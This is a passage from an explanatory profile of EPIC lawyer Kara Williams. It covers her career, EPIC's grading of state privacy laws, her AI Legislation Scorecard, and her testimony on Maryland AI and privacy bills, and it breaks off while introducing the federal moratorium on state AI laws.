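# Kara Williams: Career and Work on State AI and Privacy Law at the Electronic Privacy Information Center

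## Her training and her path from clerk to counsel at EPIC

Kara Williams is a lawyer in Washington, D.C., who works on state privacy law and artificial intelligence (AI) policy as EPIC Counsel at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research and advocacy group. Most of her work concerns bills in state legislatures. She has helped grade privacy laws and AI bills, testified at hearings, and co-written a model bill on chatbots. She first worked at EPIC as a law student in 2022 and joined its staff in 2023.

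Most public information about Williams's career comes from EPIC's website and state legislatures' bill files. A few details come from other sources, including a law journal's masthead and a contributor's note in an online magazine. The reliance on EPIC matters little for facts such as a degree or job title, but it matters more for claims about how much Williams or EPIC influenced a law.

### Education and student work

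Williams holds bachelor's degrees in journalism and sociology from Indiana University. She graduated magna cum laude from the university's Maurer School of Law in 2023, with a graduate certificate in information privacy law and policy, according to her current EPIC staff biography, *Kara Williams*. She is a member of the District of Columbia Bar.

As a student, she worked for Loretta H. Rush, chief justice of the Indiana Supreme Court, and Mark J. Dinsmore, a magistrate judge in the federal trial court for the Southern District of Indiana. Magistrate judges handle much of a federal trial court's pretrial work. She also interned at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, and was a student affiliate of Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research.

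An older version of her EPIC staff biography, also titled *Kara Williams*, lists her as a Dean's Writing Fellow for the law school's research and writing courses and a managing editor of a student-run law journal. EPIC later dropped both details. The 2022–23 masthead of the Indiana Journal of Law & Social Equality confirms the editor role, listing her among six managing editors.

### Clerk, fellow, counsel

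Williams came to EPIC in 2022 as a summer clerk, or law student intern. According to EPIC's *Jobs/Fellowships/IPIOP Clerkships*, from around that time, clerks wrote research memos on issues before Congress, went to hearings and weekly seminars, and helped with litigation. Each clerk also drafted and filed a request under the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone ask an agency for its records.

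She returned as a law fellow after graduating in 2023. The fellowship is a junior lawyer's post that lasts one year from September, and EPIC may renew it for a second. EPIC's *Careers & Internships* currently lists a fellow's duties as doing legal research, drafting complaints, briefs and testimony, writing posts for the website, and joining strategy sessions and meetings with allied groups. The 2022 terms were nearly identical, so this list probably describes her own fellowship well. Williams also testified on several Maryland bills in early 2025 while still a fellow, a public role the terms don't mention.

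EPIC promoted Williams to counsel between late May and the start of October 2025. *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium* (Williams and Winters, 2025), about a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI, still listed her as a law fellow in its May 28 author note. Her byline had changed by October 1, when *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025) argued that policymakers should define AI systems more precisely. Ben Winters, her co-author on both, is a former EPIC lawyer who had moved to the Consumer Federation of America. If she began her fellowship in September, as fellows normally do, her second year would have ended in September 2025, which fits the bylines.

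Moving from fellow to counsel seems to be common at EPIC. Its 2024 annual report lists six law fellows, including Williams (EPIC, 2025). A later, undated EPIC staff list shows three of those six as counsel and two still as fellows.

Her subject widened over the same years. In the older biography, EPIC wrote that she focused on state privacy policy and did not mention AI. Her contributor's note at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, titled *Kara Williams*, still lists her as a law fellow but gives her field as "state privacy and AI policy." EPIC uses the same phrase in her current biography and lists the topics on which she has testified: privacy, chatbots, algorithmic discrimination, surveillance pricing and data brokers. Surveillance pricing means using a person's data to set the price that person sees. Data brokers are companies that collect and sell information about people, usually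 without dealing with them directly.

The biographies are undated, but the job titles show their order, and together they show that Williams worked on AI before her promotion. This is consistent with a January 2025 report by EPIC (2025) that Williams, then a fellow, had briefed a group of state lawmakers on AI bills. Chatbots appear later in her work. In January 2026, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, objected to describing chatbots and other generative AI as if the software could think or decide. Her remit grew but stayed centered on privacy, since most of the newer topics also concern what companies do with personal data.

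### What EPIC is and who pays for it

EPIC dates from 1994. One of its early campaigns was an internet petition against the Clipper Chip, a National Security Agency design for encryption that the government could unlock. It now has programs on consumer privacy, government surveillance, online platforms, and AI and human rights. Its lawyers sue companies, submit briefs in other people's cases, file complaints with regulators and advise legislators. In 2024, for example, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI and sued RentGrow, a tenant-screening company, over alleged errors and biases in automated reports.

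EPIC takes no donations from corporations or government agencies, and its *Being a Non-profit* stresses that it has no clients, customers or shareholders. EPIC's 2024 revenue was $3,035,619, including $1,573,623 from grants and contributions and $1,373,212, or 45 percent, from court awards. Its supporters that year included the Ford Foundation and Craig Newmark Philanthropies.

These awards come from class-action settlements, in which a company pays into a fund for the people it affected. Some money often remains after they have received their shares, and a court can direct it to an organization whose work serves the same people. Lawyers call this *cy pres*, which EPIC's *Cy Pres Awards* translates as "as near as." EPIC has received such money from cases against Google and Dish Network, among others. So some of its income comes from technology companies, but through litigation against them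 and with a court's approval.

The arrangement protects EPIC from donors with a commercial interest in its positions, but it makes EPIC's income uneven. Court awards brought in $1,485,127 in 2022 and $594,511 in 2023. The arrangement also gives EPIC a financial stake in privacy litigation, which may be relevant when it argues that people should be able to sue under privacy laws. This doesn't show that the money influences EPIC's position, and many consumer groups without such income argue the same.

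EPIC (2025) wrote in a letter to courts and lawyers that it spends the awards partly on testimony and technical assistance to lawmakers, which is the kind of work Williams does. Technical assistance usually means reading a draft bill and suggesting wording.

### How an advocate takes part in a state bill

EPIC writes *model bills*, which are draft laws for legislators to adapt and introduce. Legislators in Massachusetts, Maine, Illinois, Maryland and Vermont have introduced versions of them. The drafting is partly tactical. In September 2024, EPIC and the nonprofit Consumer Reports published a model privacy law as a set of amendments to Connecticut's existing act. EPIC considered that act full of loopholes, but industry groups were recommending it to other states and many lawmakers wanted to start from its text.

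Advocates also brief legislators outside hearings. In January 2025, Williams addressed the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, which has more than 200 members from both parties and nearly every state. Its organizers had asked EPIC to discuss AI bills then pending in Connecticut and Texas. Unlike testimony to one committee on a single bill, such a briefing can reach people who will write bills in dozens of states.

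After a legislator introduces a bill, the presiding officers send it to a committee, which normally holds a public hearing. Advocates can submit written testimony, a letter or memo that gives their group's position, its reasons and often the exact wording changes it wants. They can also testify orally at the hearing, commonly for two or three minutes, after which members may ask questions. Most of the legal detail goes in the written testimony because committee staff can work from it when they redraft the bill.

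In Maryland, where Williams has testified often, witnesses also register a position on the bill. "Favorable" means they support it as it stands, "unfavorable" means they oppose it, and "favorable with amendments" means they want it to pass with changes. Williams's testimony on Maryland's H.B. 1331, an AI bill, was in substance favorable with amendments. EPIC (2025) reported that she supported the bill but asked for tighter definitions, a right to an explanation after a decision, and a right to sue. The next day, EPIC (2025) reported that she had opposed another Maryland bill, H.B. 1365, which would have weakened the state's new privacy law before it took effect.

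Maryland's S.B. 936 began as a copy of a Virginia bill that EPIC considered weak. Its sponsor, Senator Katie Fry Hester, presented amendments at the hearing, and EPIC (2025) described the amended version as much stronger. A bill file that lists only "testified in support" therefore does not show which version the witness supported.

Work on a law can continue after it passes, because the statute may leave details to an agency. Colorado's law on automated decision-making requires the state's attorney general to adopt rules before January 1, 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General's Office. EPIC and two other groups filed written comments on the draft rules for that law and for a separate chatbot law, and Williams spoke at the public hearing on October 26, 2026, according to EPIC's *U.S. State Privacy Laws*.

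In all of these settings she presents EPIC's position. Articles published under her name are better evidence of her own views, although she has often written them with a colleague.

### The legal terms in these bills

A *comprehensive privacy law* is a state law on personal data that applies across industries, while older American statutes tend to cover one sector, such as health care. These laws differ most in what they let companies collect. A *data minimization* rule lets a company collect and use only the personal data it needs to provide what the person asked for. A weather app could use a person's location to give a forecast, but not keep it to build an advertising profile. Maryland passed a rule of this kind in 2024, and Williams attended the signing. The common alternative lets a company collect any data it wants if it discloses the purpose in a privacy policy.

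A *private right of action* lets an injured person sue. Without one, only officials, usually the state attorney general, can enforce the law. Virginia's privacy law has none, and EPIC told a U.S. Senate committee in July 2025 that 16 other states had enacted laws largely based on Virginia's. Advocates want the right because an attorney general's office has the staff for only a few cases. Businesses resist it because even weak lawsuits are expensive to defend.

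Many state AI bills use the term *high-risk AI* for systems that help make *consequential decisions*, which are decisions with large effects on a person's life, such as those about jobs, housing or health care. The label depends on how someone uses a system and has little to do with how advanced it is, so a crude program that scores rental applicants can be high-risk even though a more capable chatbot that drafts party invitations is not. *Algorithmic discrimination* is the use of an automated system that treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race or disability. It can be unintentional, so an employer could be responsible for a hiring tool that screens out disabled applicants even if nobody designed it to.

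Most of these bills divide duties between the *developer*, who builds or modifies an AI system, and the *deployer*, who uses it in decisions or offers it to users. If a software company sells a résumé-screening tool to a hospital, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own hiring is both.

*Strict liability* is legal responsibility for harm even when the company took all reasonable care. An injured person must still show that the product caused the harm. Under negligence, the more usual standard, they must also show that the company was careless.

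*Preemption* occurs when federal law overrides state law, or state law overrides local law. It can be partial, with Congress setting a minimum and letting states go further, or Congress can set a single rule that displaces everything the states have done. EPIC objects to the second approach when the federal rule is weak. It told a congressional committee considering the SECURE Data Act that such a law would be worse than having no federal privacy law. The *moratorium* that Williams and Winters criticized in May 2025 went further in that it would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place.

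## How she grades privacy laws and AI bills

Williams co-wrote *The State of Privacy*, which grades privacy laws that states have already passed, and is the only named author of the *AI Legislation Scorecard*, a checklist for AI bills. EPIC was grading legislation before she joined. Its *Grading on a Curve* (2019) assessed privacy bills in Congress.

### How the privacy grades work

*The State of Privacy* (2024) graded the 14 comprehensive privacy laws that states had passed by February 2024. Six laws got an F, none got an A, and California's got the only B. Williams wrote the paper with Caitriona Fitzgerald, EPIC's deputy director, and R.J. Cross, who directs a data privacy campaign at U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group.

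In January 2025 EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund published an update covering 19 laws. Williams's credit for this edition comes from EPIC's press release, *States get failing grades for privacy laws, but tide may be turning* (2025), which calls her "report co-author." Much of the update repeats the 2024 text, so the credit seems fair.

A law can earn 100 points in ten categories:

| Category | Points |
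|---|---|
| Enforcement by officials, including power to write rules | 22 |
| Private right of action | 14 |
| Data minimization | 14 |
| Limits on secondary uses and transfers of data | 12 |
| Profiling and impact assessments | 12 |
| Bans on manipulative design and unfair marketing | 7 |
| Definitions | 6 |
| Rights to see, correct and delete data | 6 |
| Ban on discriminatory uses of data | 5 |
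| Data security | 2 |

A law can also earn up to 23 bonus points, ten of them for setting up an independent privacy agency. It can lose up to 12, mostly for broad exemptions.

Half of the 100 points are for official enforcement, private lawsuits and data minimization. The rights to see, correct and delete data, which all 19 laws include in some form, are worth only six. The authors reason that few people have the time to send requests to every company that holds their data.

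Most categories break down further. A private right of action is worth seven points, plus four if a court can order the company to stop the violation and three if the law provides statutory damages, which are amounts fixed in advance. The score for official enforcement depends partly on the *right to cure*, which gives a company time to fix a violation and avoid a penalty. A law gets six points if it has no mandatory cure period and zero if it has a permanent one.

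The only cut-off the authors give between grades is that every F law scored below 20. The 2025 scores give a rough idea of the others. The three D laws scored 20 to 22, the five C laws (counting pluses and minuses) scored 30 to 42, Maryland got a B- with 52, and California got a B+ with 69. The scale is generous, since a law can pass with a fifth of the points. Three scores differ slightly between the summary table and the state profiles, including Maryland's, which is 52 in one place and 51 in the other, but none of the differences changes a letter grade.

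EPIC's press release for the update wrongly announced eight Fs. The report's summary table lists nine: Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Texas, Utah and Virginia. Its chapter on failing laws also counts nine. *Almost half of state consumer privacy laws fail to protect individuals' data*, Smalley's article for the news site The Record, repeated the error, and so did EPIC's comments to a congressional working group. LexisNexis (2025) had the right number, as did EPIC's *Georgia Consumer Privacy and Protection Act (SB 111)* (2025), a handout giving a pending Georgia bill an F.

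### Maryland against Virginia

Maryland and Virginia are 41 points apart in the 2025 summary table, although their laws share some large gaps. The points below are the maximum for each provision.

| Provision | Points | Maryland | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies may collect only the data needed for what a person requested | 7 | Yes | No |
| Stricter limits on collecting sensitive data, such as health data | 4 | Yes | No |
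| Ban on selling sensitive data | 4 | Yes | No |
| Ban on targeted advertising to minors | 3 (bonus) | Yes | No |
| Private right of action | 14 | No | No |
| Power for officials to write rules | 8 | No | No |
| Ban on discrimination beyond existing law | 5 | No | No |

The four provisions that only Maryland has are worth up to 18 points, so more than half of the gap must come from other criteria. Exemptions are probably part of it. A law can lose up to three points for exempting pseudonymous data, in which something like a device number replaces a person's name, and Maryland's law has no such exemption.

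Virginia also does badly on the right to cure. Its attorney general must give a company 30 days to fix a violation before suing, according to Usercentrics, which sells privacy compliance software. When the bill passed, the Consumer Federation of America (2021) objected that businesses could charge people more for opting out of targeted advertising. A law earns two points for banning this.

Maryland's law got a B- even though it lost 22 points for having no private right of action and no rulemaking power. The update calls the law's anti-discrimination clause stronger than those in earlier state laws, but the clause earns no points under the grading criteria because it covers only discrimination that was already illegal.

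### Whether the laws are copies

Williams said in 2024 that grading the laws made it clear they were "almost all copy-and-paste versions of a bill industry originally wrote." EPIC published the remark in *State Laws are Failing to Protect Privacy*, its press release for the first edition, and reused it a year later.

The evidence of industry influence is strong for Virginia's privacy law and the state laws closest to it. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, citing a Reuters investigation, report that Amazon gave the Virginia bill to its sponsor. The text came from a Washington State proposal that Amazon, Comcast and Microsoft had lobbied to weaken in 2019. Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah then passed versions of Virginia's law. Kentucky Senator Whitney Westerfield, who had sponsored a stronger bill, told a Vermont committee that everyone had said to follow Virginia but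 nobody could explain why.

"Copy-and-paste" fits the other states less well. In the 2024 edition, the 13 laws outside California scored from 4 points in Iowa to 42 in Colorado, a wide range for laws described as copies. Colorado let its attorney general write detailed rules. Oregon's law came out of a working group led by its attorney general, and it exempts fewer organizations. The report also cites a count of 445 lobbyists and firms working for technology companies in 31 states, which shows how hard the companies lobbied but doesn't establish who wrote each law.

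In the 2024 report, Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that every law except California's "closely" followed a model that industry first drafted. This claim is easier to defend, since laws can share a structure and still differ on important provisions. By the time EPIC repeated the stronger version, Maryland had taken text similar to Connecticut's, which industry lobbyists favored, and turned it into the second-highest-scoring law in the country.

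### The AI Legislation Scorecard

EPIC published Williams's *AI Legislation Scorecard* on June 25, 2024. She credits five EPIC colleagues as contributors. She drew on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a proposed Online Civil Rights Act written by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, and the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

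Williams moderated the scorecard's launch panel, according to EPIC's *AI Legislation Scorecard* web page. One panelist, Nik Marda of Mozilla, said the scorecard showed that "we actually know a lot about how to regulate AI already" (EPIC, 2024).

The scorecard has ten parts. Part 1 covers definitions, and the most important is *consequential use*, Williams's broader version of what many bills call high-risk AI. A use counts if it could meaningfully affect someone's safety or well-being, including their mental health or reputation. It also counts if the system's output helps someone make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person's rights or opportunities, or if it can affect access to critical services or significantly change their price. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to a distressed user could therefore be covered, even if nobody uses it to make a decision about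 a person.

Part 2 sets baseline requirements. A bill should cover every consequential use, even when AI is not the "sole" or "controlling" factor in a decision. Otherwise an employer might avoid the law by having a manager sign off on a ranking that software produced. Companies would also have to disclose AI-generated content. They would need creators' consent to train on their work and would have to pay them fairly, unless the copyright doctrine of fair use applied.

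Part 3 would prohibit developers and deployers from building or using systems that cause algorithmic discrimination. Williams specifies that a duty of care alone is not enough. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent discrimination, and a company that does so may not be liable if its system discriminates anyway. Under her rule, the discriminatory result is itself the violation, which helps people who can't find out how careful a company was. But she doesn't say how large a difference between groups would count as discrimination, which matters because almost any screening tool will produce some difference.

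Part 4 lists uses that a bill should ban: emotion recognition and similar systems that infer personal attributes, social scoring, nonconsensual deepfakes, and facial recognition that compares one face against a database of many. A bill should also include a way to add to the list. Part 5 applies data minimization to AI. Developers could use personal data only if it was necessary for a specific product and the person had expressly consented. They would have to delete the source data when training ended or within two years, whichever came first.

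Part 6, on transparency and accountability, is the longest. Before deployment, developers would have to show deployers that the system works for its intended use and does not cause algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would then have to arrange an audit and an impact assessment at least once a year, and again after any material change to the system, its data or its setting. Auditors would need to be independent and have qualifications relevant to the sector. Williams lists twelve subjects the audits and assessments must cover, including the quality of the training data, foreseeable misuse, tests for bias, and whether performance gets worse over time.

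A deployer whose results showed signs of bias would have to pause the system until it fixed the problem, and retire it if it could not. Companies would send their results to regulators without waiting for a request and publish a summary in plain language. They could withhold trade secrets, but not information they merely considered "proprietary" or "confidential."

Part 7 requires data security measures, such as encrypting or otherwise protecting stored data and reporting breaches. Part 8 prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers and people who use their rights under the law. It also bans interface designs that manipulate people's choices.

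Part 9 covers individual rights. People would get notice of a consequential use early enough to opt out, and anyone who opted out would get a decision from a human. Opting out could not leave them worse off, so a landlord could not reject an applicant for refusing automated screening. People who didn't opt out could still correct wrong data, ask for an explanation and request human review. Deployers would therefore have to keep a human process alongside the automated one, which would reduce their savings from automation. Williams would also bar "unexplainable" systems from consequential uses. She doesn't define the word, and a strict reading could exclude most large neural networks.

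Part 10 covers enforcement. Individuals could sue both developers and deployers and recover statutory damages. State officials could investigate, make companies delete algorithms built with unauthorized data, and take the profits. Companies would get time to cure only violations they found through their own testing. Federal law could not preempt stronger state laws, and state law could not preempt stronger local ones.

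The right to sue was already contested. Earlier that month, Vermont's governor had vetoed a privacy bill that included such a right, arguing that the bill would make the state less attractive to businesses, according to StateScoop's *New AI scorecard can assess strength of state, federal legislation*.

### A checklist without scores

The AI scorecard has no points, letter grades or total score, though Williams marks two items as a "bonus."

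This makes it flexible. Williams notes that not every item will matter for a narrow bill, and a user can skip the irrelevant ones without lowering a score. A legislator can also use it to find missing provisions, which probably helps more during drafting than a number would. But nobody can use it to rank bills or track whether they are getting stronger. Without weights, two careful readers could disagree about whether a bill with strict audits but no right to sue is better than one with a right to sue but no strict audits.

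EPIC offered to "grade" specific AI bills when it launched the tool, and gave Williams as the contact. It does not appear to have published any scored AI bill since, and the tool's web page lists none. The checklist may still have shaped her testimony. In 2025, she asked Maryland legislators to amend an AI bill to include a right to an explanation and a right to sue, both of which were already on the checklist.

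### What the grades measure

The privacy grades measure how closely a law matches what EPIC and U.S. PIRG want, not whether people in California actually have more privacy than people in Iowa. The two groups looked only at the text of each law and any regulations under it. Six of the 19 laws, including Maryland's, had not yet taken effect when the update came out. The groups left enforcement funding out of the scores because states budget for it in different ways, although they say even a strong law is meaningless without it.

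A law with a high score can also have practical problems. Maryland's minimization rule depends on what a consumer has "requested," a standard that AdExchanger, an advertising trade publication, called somewhat ambiguous.

EPIC uses the grades for lobbying as well as analysis. It cited them to a Maryland Senate committee in February 2024, while legislators were considering the bill that later earned a B-. The same month, the ACLU of Maine promoted a pending state bill by saying it would earn an A.

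Someone with different preferences could grade the same laws very differently. *The State of Privacy* (Johnson, 2026), which shares its main title with EPIC's report, compared 21 state laws for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Johnson advises Congress to leave out data minimization, because it limits innovation that benefits consumers, and a private right of action, because it exposes companies to the cost of meritless lawsuits. Johnson also favors a guaranteed right to cure and opposes making websites honor universal opt-out signals, which are browser settings that refuse tracking on all sites at once. A law that followed this advice could lose 42 of EPIC's 100 points.

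Johnson's recommendations, like EPIC's criteria, are policy preferences, so they don't show that the criteria are wrong. But a reader who agrees with Johnson would learn little from EPIC's F grades.

The update gives reasons for its weights. It argues that disclosure fails to limit data collection because companies can list any purpose in a privacy policy that few people read, and that data a company never collects cannot leak. To support letting individuals sue, it cites the limited resources of attorneys general and, mainly, Illinois's 2008 biometric data law, which allows such lawsuits. A case under that law led the facial recognition company Clearview AI to agree to stop selling its face database to private companies. This is evidence of a real result, though from a single case.

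The other objection, made by Johnson, is that a patchwork of state laws is expensive for companies that operate across state lines and confusing for consumers. Johnson wants a federal law that preempts all of them. The update replies that lobbyists use the appeal of consistency to keep strong provisions out, and that each state that adopts a weak model makes it harder for the next to do better. This reply is incomplete because it doesn't estimate what the differences between state laws cost businesses.

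But Johnson's own comparison somewhat weakens the cost argument, because Johnson found more agreement than disagreement among the state laws, and 19 of the 21 use the same basic definition of personal data. This also supports the milder version of Williams's point, that most of the laws share a template.

As of June 2026, 21 states had comprehensive privacy laws. Nineteen passed them between 2018 and 2024, and none did in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). Alabama and Oklahoma have since passed theirs. Some counts, including CCIA's *2025 State Privacy Landscape* (2025), are one higher because they include Florida. EPIC and Johnson exclude Florida because its law applies only to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue.

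The 2025 grades are now partly out of date. Eight states had amended their laws by mid-2025, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals, including four that had received Fs: Kentucky, Texas, Utah and Virginia. Virginia has also banned the sale of precise location data since July 2026, which could earn it points for limiting transfers of sensitive data.

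## Her case for state rules on high-risk AI and personal data

In January 2025, Williams spoke to the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group about the Connecticut and Texas bills. According to EPIC, she asked the group's 200 or so members to prohibit algorithmic discrimination, write broad definitions without loopholes, and provide strong enforcement, including a private right of action. Over the next five weeks, she made the same requests to Maryland legislators, who were considering two bills on high-risk AI.

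### Two Maryland bills on high-risk AI

Senator Hester sponsored S.B. 936 and Delegate Lily Qi sponsored H.B. 1331. Both bills would have required companies to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions and to let people correct wrong data and appeal. The table shows some differences between the original versions, based on the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note, Senate Bill 936* (2025) and *Fiscal and Policy Note, House Bill 1331* (2025).

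| | S.B. 936 | H.B. 1331 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Reasonable precautions |
| Impact assessments by deployers | Before first use, and 90 days before a significant update | Every year, and within 90 days after a substantial change |
| Lawsuits by individuals | Against deployers only, at least 180 days after filing a discrimination complaint | No suits for damages under the state's consumer protection act |
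| Largest fine per violation | $10,000, if willful | $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeat |
| Exemptions | Many insurers and some health care organizations | Some deployers with fewer than 50 employees |

Williams testified in person on S.B. 936 on February 27, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2025) lists her position as favorable with amendments. Groups with very different views chose the same position, including Consumer Reports, the AFL-CIO (a federation of labor unions), the Maryland Tech Council and an insurers' association.

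Fitzgerald and Williams signed EPIC's written testimony, *(Maryland) S.B. 936*, which starts with the bill's definitions. The bill covered systems "specifically intended to autonomously make" a consequential decision or to be a substantial factor in one. EPIC warned that a developer could avoid the first part by adding a disclaimer to its terms of service. The second part was also narrow, because AI counted as a substantial factor only if it was the "principal basis" for a decision or changed the outcome. That left the loophole Williams had warned about in her scorecard, in which an employee rubber-stamps the software's recommendations. The bill also exempted any "narrow procedural task," a phrase EPIC traced to the European Union's AI Act. An employer might claim that screening résumés qualified.

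EPIC's main evidence that definitions matter came from New York City, which requires employers to audit AI hiring tools for bias every year and publish the results. Researchers from Cornell University, Data & Society and Consumer Reports looked at 391 employers and found that fewer than 20 had posted the required audits or notices. They partly blamed wording that let employers decide whether the law applied to them. Employers that used no covered tool had nothing to post, so the figure doesn't show how many broke the law. But the city would also have trouble telling which employers were exempt and which were violating the law, which supports EPIC's point.

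EPIC also wanted to remove the duty of reasonable care, which it thought was too weak. It argued that civil rights law prohibits discrimination no matter how careful a company is, and that the bill would therefore have treated discrimination by software as less serious. This argument simplifies the law a little, because an employer can sometimes defend a practice that has unequal effects by showing that the business needs it.

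Both bills also contained a *rebuttable presumption*. If a company met the bill's other requirements, which were largely paperwork, a court would assume it had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. EPIC wanted this removed from both bills, and the state's consumer protection lawyers agreed. Abrams (2025), an assistant attorney general, told the House committee that the presumption in H.B. 1331 would make the attorney general's office prove a lack of care twice, probably with the same evidence. Because the office would have brought these cases, it had an interest in making them easier, but it was also well placed to judge how the presumption would affect them.

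EPIC overstated its complaint that S.B. 936 gave companies an "unlimited" right to cure violations. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services described a 45-day cure period that the attorney general could grant or refuse. EPIC may have meant that this option had no expiry date. Hester's amendments limited it to the law's first year, and EPIC accepted that as a compromise, although Williams's scorecard is stricter.

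The amendments also addressed EPIC's other main objections by rewriting the definitions, dropping the duty of care and the presumption, and stopping developers from withholding information merely because they considered it "confidential" or "proprietary." EPIC told the committee not to advance the bill without the amendments.

H.B. 1331 was closer to what EPIC wanted, but in *(Maryland) H.B. 1331*, which Fitzgerald and Williams also signed, EPIC still asked for ten changes. Several would have extended the bill to workers, insurance, government benefits, and the price of a service as well as its denial. Another would have removed an exception that let a company refuse an appeal it judged to be against the person's "best interest." The Maryland General Assembly lists Williams as an in-person witness at the March 4 hearing.

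EPIC also wanted people to get an explanation after an adverse decision, since nobody can correct wrong data without knowing which data the system used. Its proposed definition of "substantial factor" included any AI output that was even a "partial basis" for a decision. That would have closed the rubber-stamp loophole, but it would also have covered uses in which the software had very little influence.

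The last request was a private right of action, again because the attorney general's office has limited resources. The office told legislative analysts that enforcing either bill might take as many as 11 more staff, at a cost of up to $1.4 million in the first year. The analysts thought it was unclear whether the office would need the extra staff.

### The opposition and what passed instead

TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, opposed S.B. 936 and asked for dozens of changes, many the opposite of EPIC's. It wanted to define algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law, guarantee companies 90 days to fix violations, and remove the right to sue. It also argued that the detailed disclosures would confuse consumers, expose trade secrets, and help foreign competitors. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2025) predicted "disclosure fatigue," in which people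 get so many notices that they stop reading them, and considered the February 2026 deadline too short. These are reasonable practical concerns, and the deadline would have been easy to move.

The opponents' cost estimate was much weaker. In *Please oppose SB 936 and protect AI innovation in Maryland* (2025), the technology trade group Chamber of Progress estimated that compliance would cost $285 million, and the same again each time companies updated all their models. The group started with a U.S. AI market of $66.2 billion and assigned Maryland 2.5 percent of it, the state's share of the country's online searches about AI. It then took 17.22 percent of the result, based on a European study's estimate of how much the EU's AI Act would add to the cost of building a system. But searches are a poor guide to where companies build or use AI, and the calculation assumes that S.B. 936 covered the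 whole market, though the bill was mostly about high-risk systems.

Chamber of Progress also complained, in *Oppose HB 1331 Developers and Deployers of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), that the bill's definition of AI was vague enough to include most consumer software. But Maryland already used nearly the same definition for state agencies, and most of the bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems.

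Neither bill became law. BillTrack50 (2025) lists S.B. 936 as dead on April 8, 2025, and the Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection* (2025) page for H.B. 1331 shows no action after the hearing. Legislators instead passed H.B. 956, which created a workgroup to study AI regulation. Governor Wes Moore signed it on April 22, according to Stateside's *2025 State Legislative Session Takeaways* (2025). The workgroup must report every year from July 2026 and will end in June 2029, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note, House Bill 956* (2025). TechNet had called a workgroup "the best first step," so the industry side got much of what it wanted that year.

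### Defending Maryland's data minimization rule

Williams had more success defending Maryland's 2024 privacy law. H.B. 1365, from Delegate Andrea Fletcher Harrison, would have changed the law's data minimization rule before the law took effect in October 2025. The rule limited companies to collecting data "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide what the consumer had requested. The bill would have let them collect data that was "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for purposes they had disclosed.

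According to EPIC, Williams testified against the bill. She also co-signed a letter from EPIC and Consumer Reports (2025), in which the two groups repeated EPIC's argument that companies can get around a disclosure rule by listing every possible purpose. Abrams (2025) opposed the bill for the same reason and added that changing the rule would penalize companies that had already started preparing for it.

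The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued for the change. CCIA (2025) said the new wording would match rules in Europe, California and elsewhere that cover more than 610 million people, and that an unusual standard would discourage companies from serving Maryland. It also said the existing rule blocked extra data collection even when a consumer had agreed to it, and could prevent companies from offering accessibility tools such as voice recognition.

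CCIA's letter misstates both the existing rule and the proposed one. It gives the existing standard as "strictly necessary," but the text of H.B. 1365, the Maryland General Assembly's *Commercial Law* (2025), shows that the bill would have replaced a looser standard, "reasonably necessary and proportionate." CCIA cites a different subsection, so the stricter phrase probably comes from the law's separate rule for sensitive data. The letter also lists "proportionate" among the bill's requirements, although the bill would have deleted that word, and omits "as disclosed to the consumer," the phrase the bill's opponents objected to most.

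These errors weaken the accessibility argument, since a company could probably show that voice data is reasonably necessary for a voice tool someone has asked to use. The point about consent is stronger because the ordinary rule had no exception for consent either. Someone happy to trade extra data for a free service might not have been able to.

EPIC and Consumer Reports answered the argument for uniformity by pointing out that Connecticut, long the industry's preferred model, was considering Maryland's standard. H.B. 1365 stalled after its March 4 hearing, and LegiPlex's *Maryland House Bill HB1365 Latest Draft* (2025) still showed the original text after the session. The attorney general's office also opposed the bill, so it's hard to say how much EPIC's testimony helped stall it.

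### Data brokers and surveillance pricing

In March 2026 Williams, by then counsel, testified for two more Maryland privacy bills and a chatbot bill, EPIC (2026) reported. H.B. 1220 would have made data brokers register with the state. In testimony that Williams co-signed, EPIC (2026) also suggested a single website where people could tell every broker to delete their data, like California's, which 215,000 people signed up for in the first month. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce (2026) objected that the definition of "data broker" could cover ordinary businesses, and the bill did not advance past its hearing. H.B. 895, a ban on surveillance pricing by food retailers, passed. In *(Maryland) H.B. 895*, EPIC had asked legislators to extend the ban beyond groceries and narrow an exception for discounts, warning that a store could otherwise raise the list price of a $5 box of cereal to $9 and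 offer each shopper a different "discount." Moore signed the bill on April 28, 2026, and it took effect on October 1, but Consumer Reports said industry-backed changes had left it unlikely to work. The final law exempts loyalty program prices and gives shoppers no right to sue.

### Her article against the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Williams and Winters published their article against it on May 28, while the bill was before the Senate. The best-known case for the moratorium came from Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas at Austin's law school, and Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a think tank. AEI, another think tank, credits Thierer with proposing the idea.

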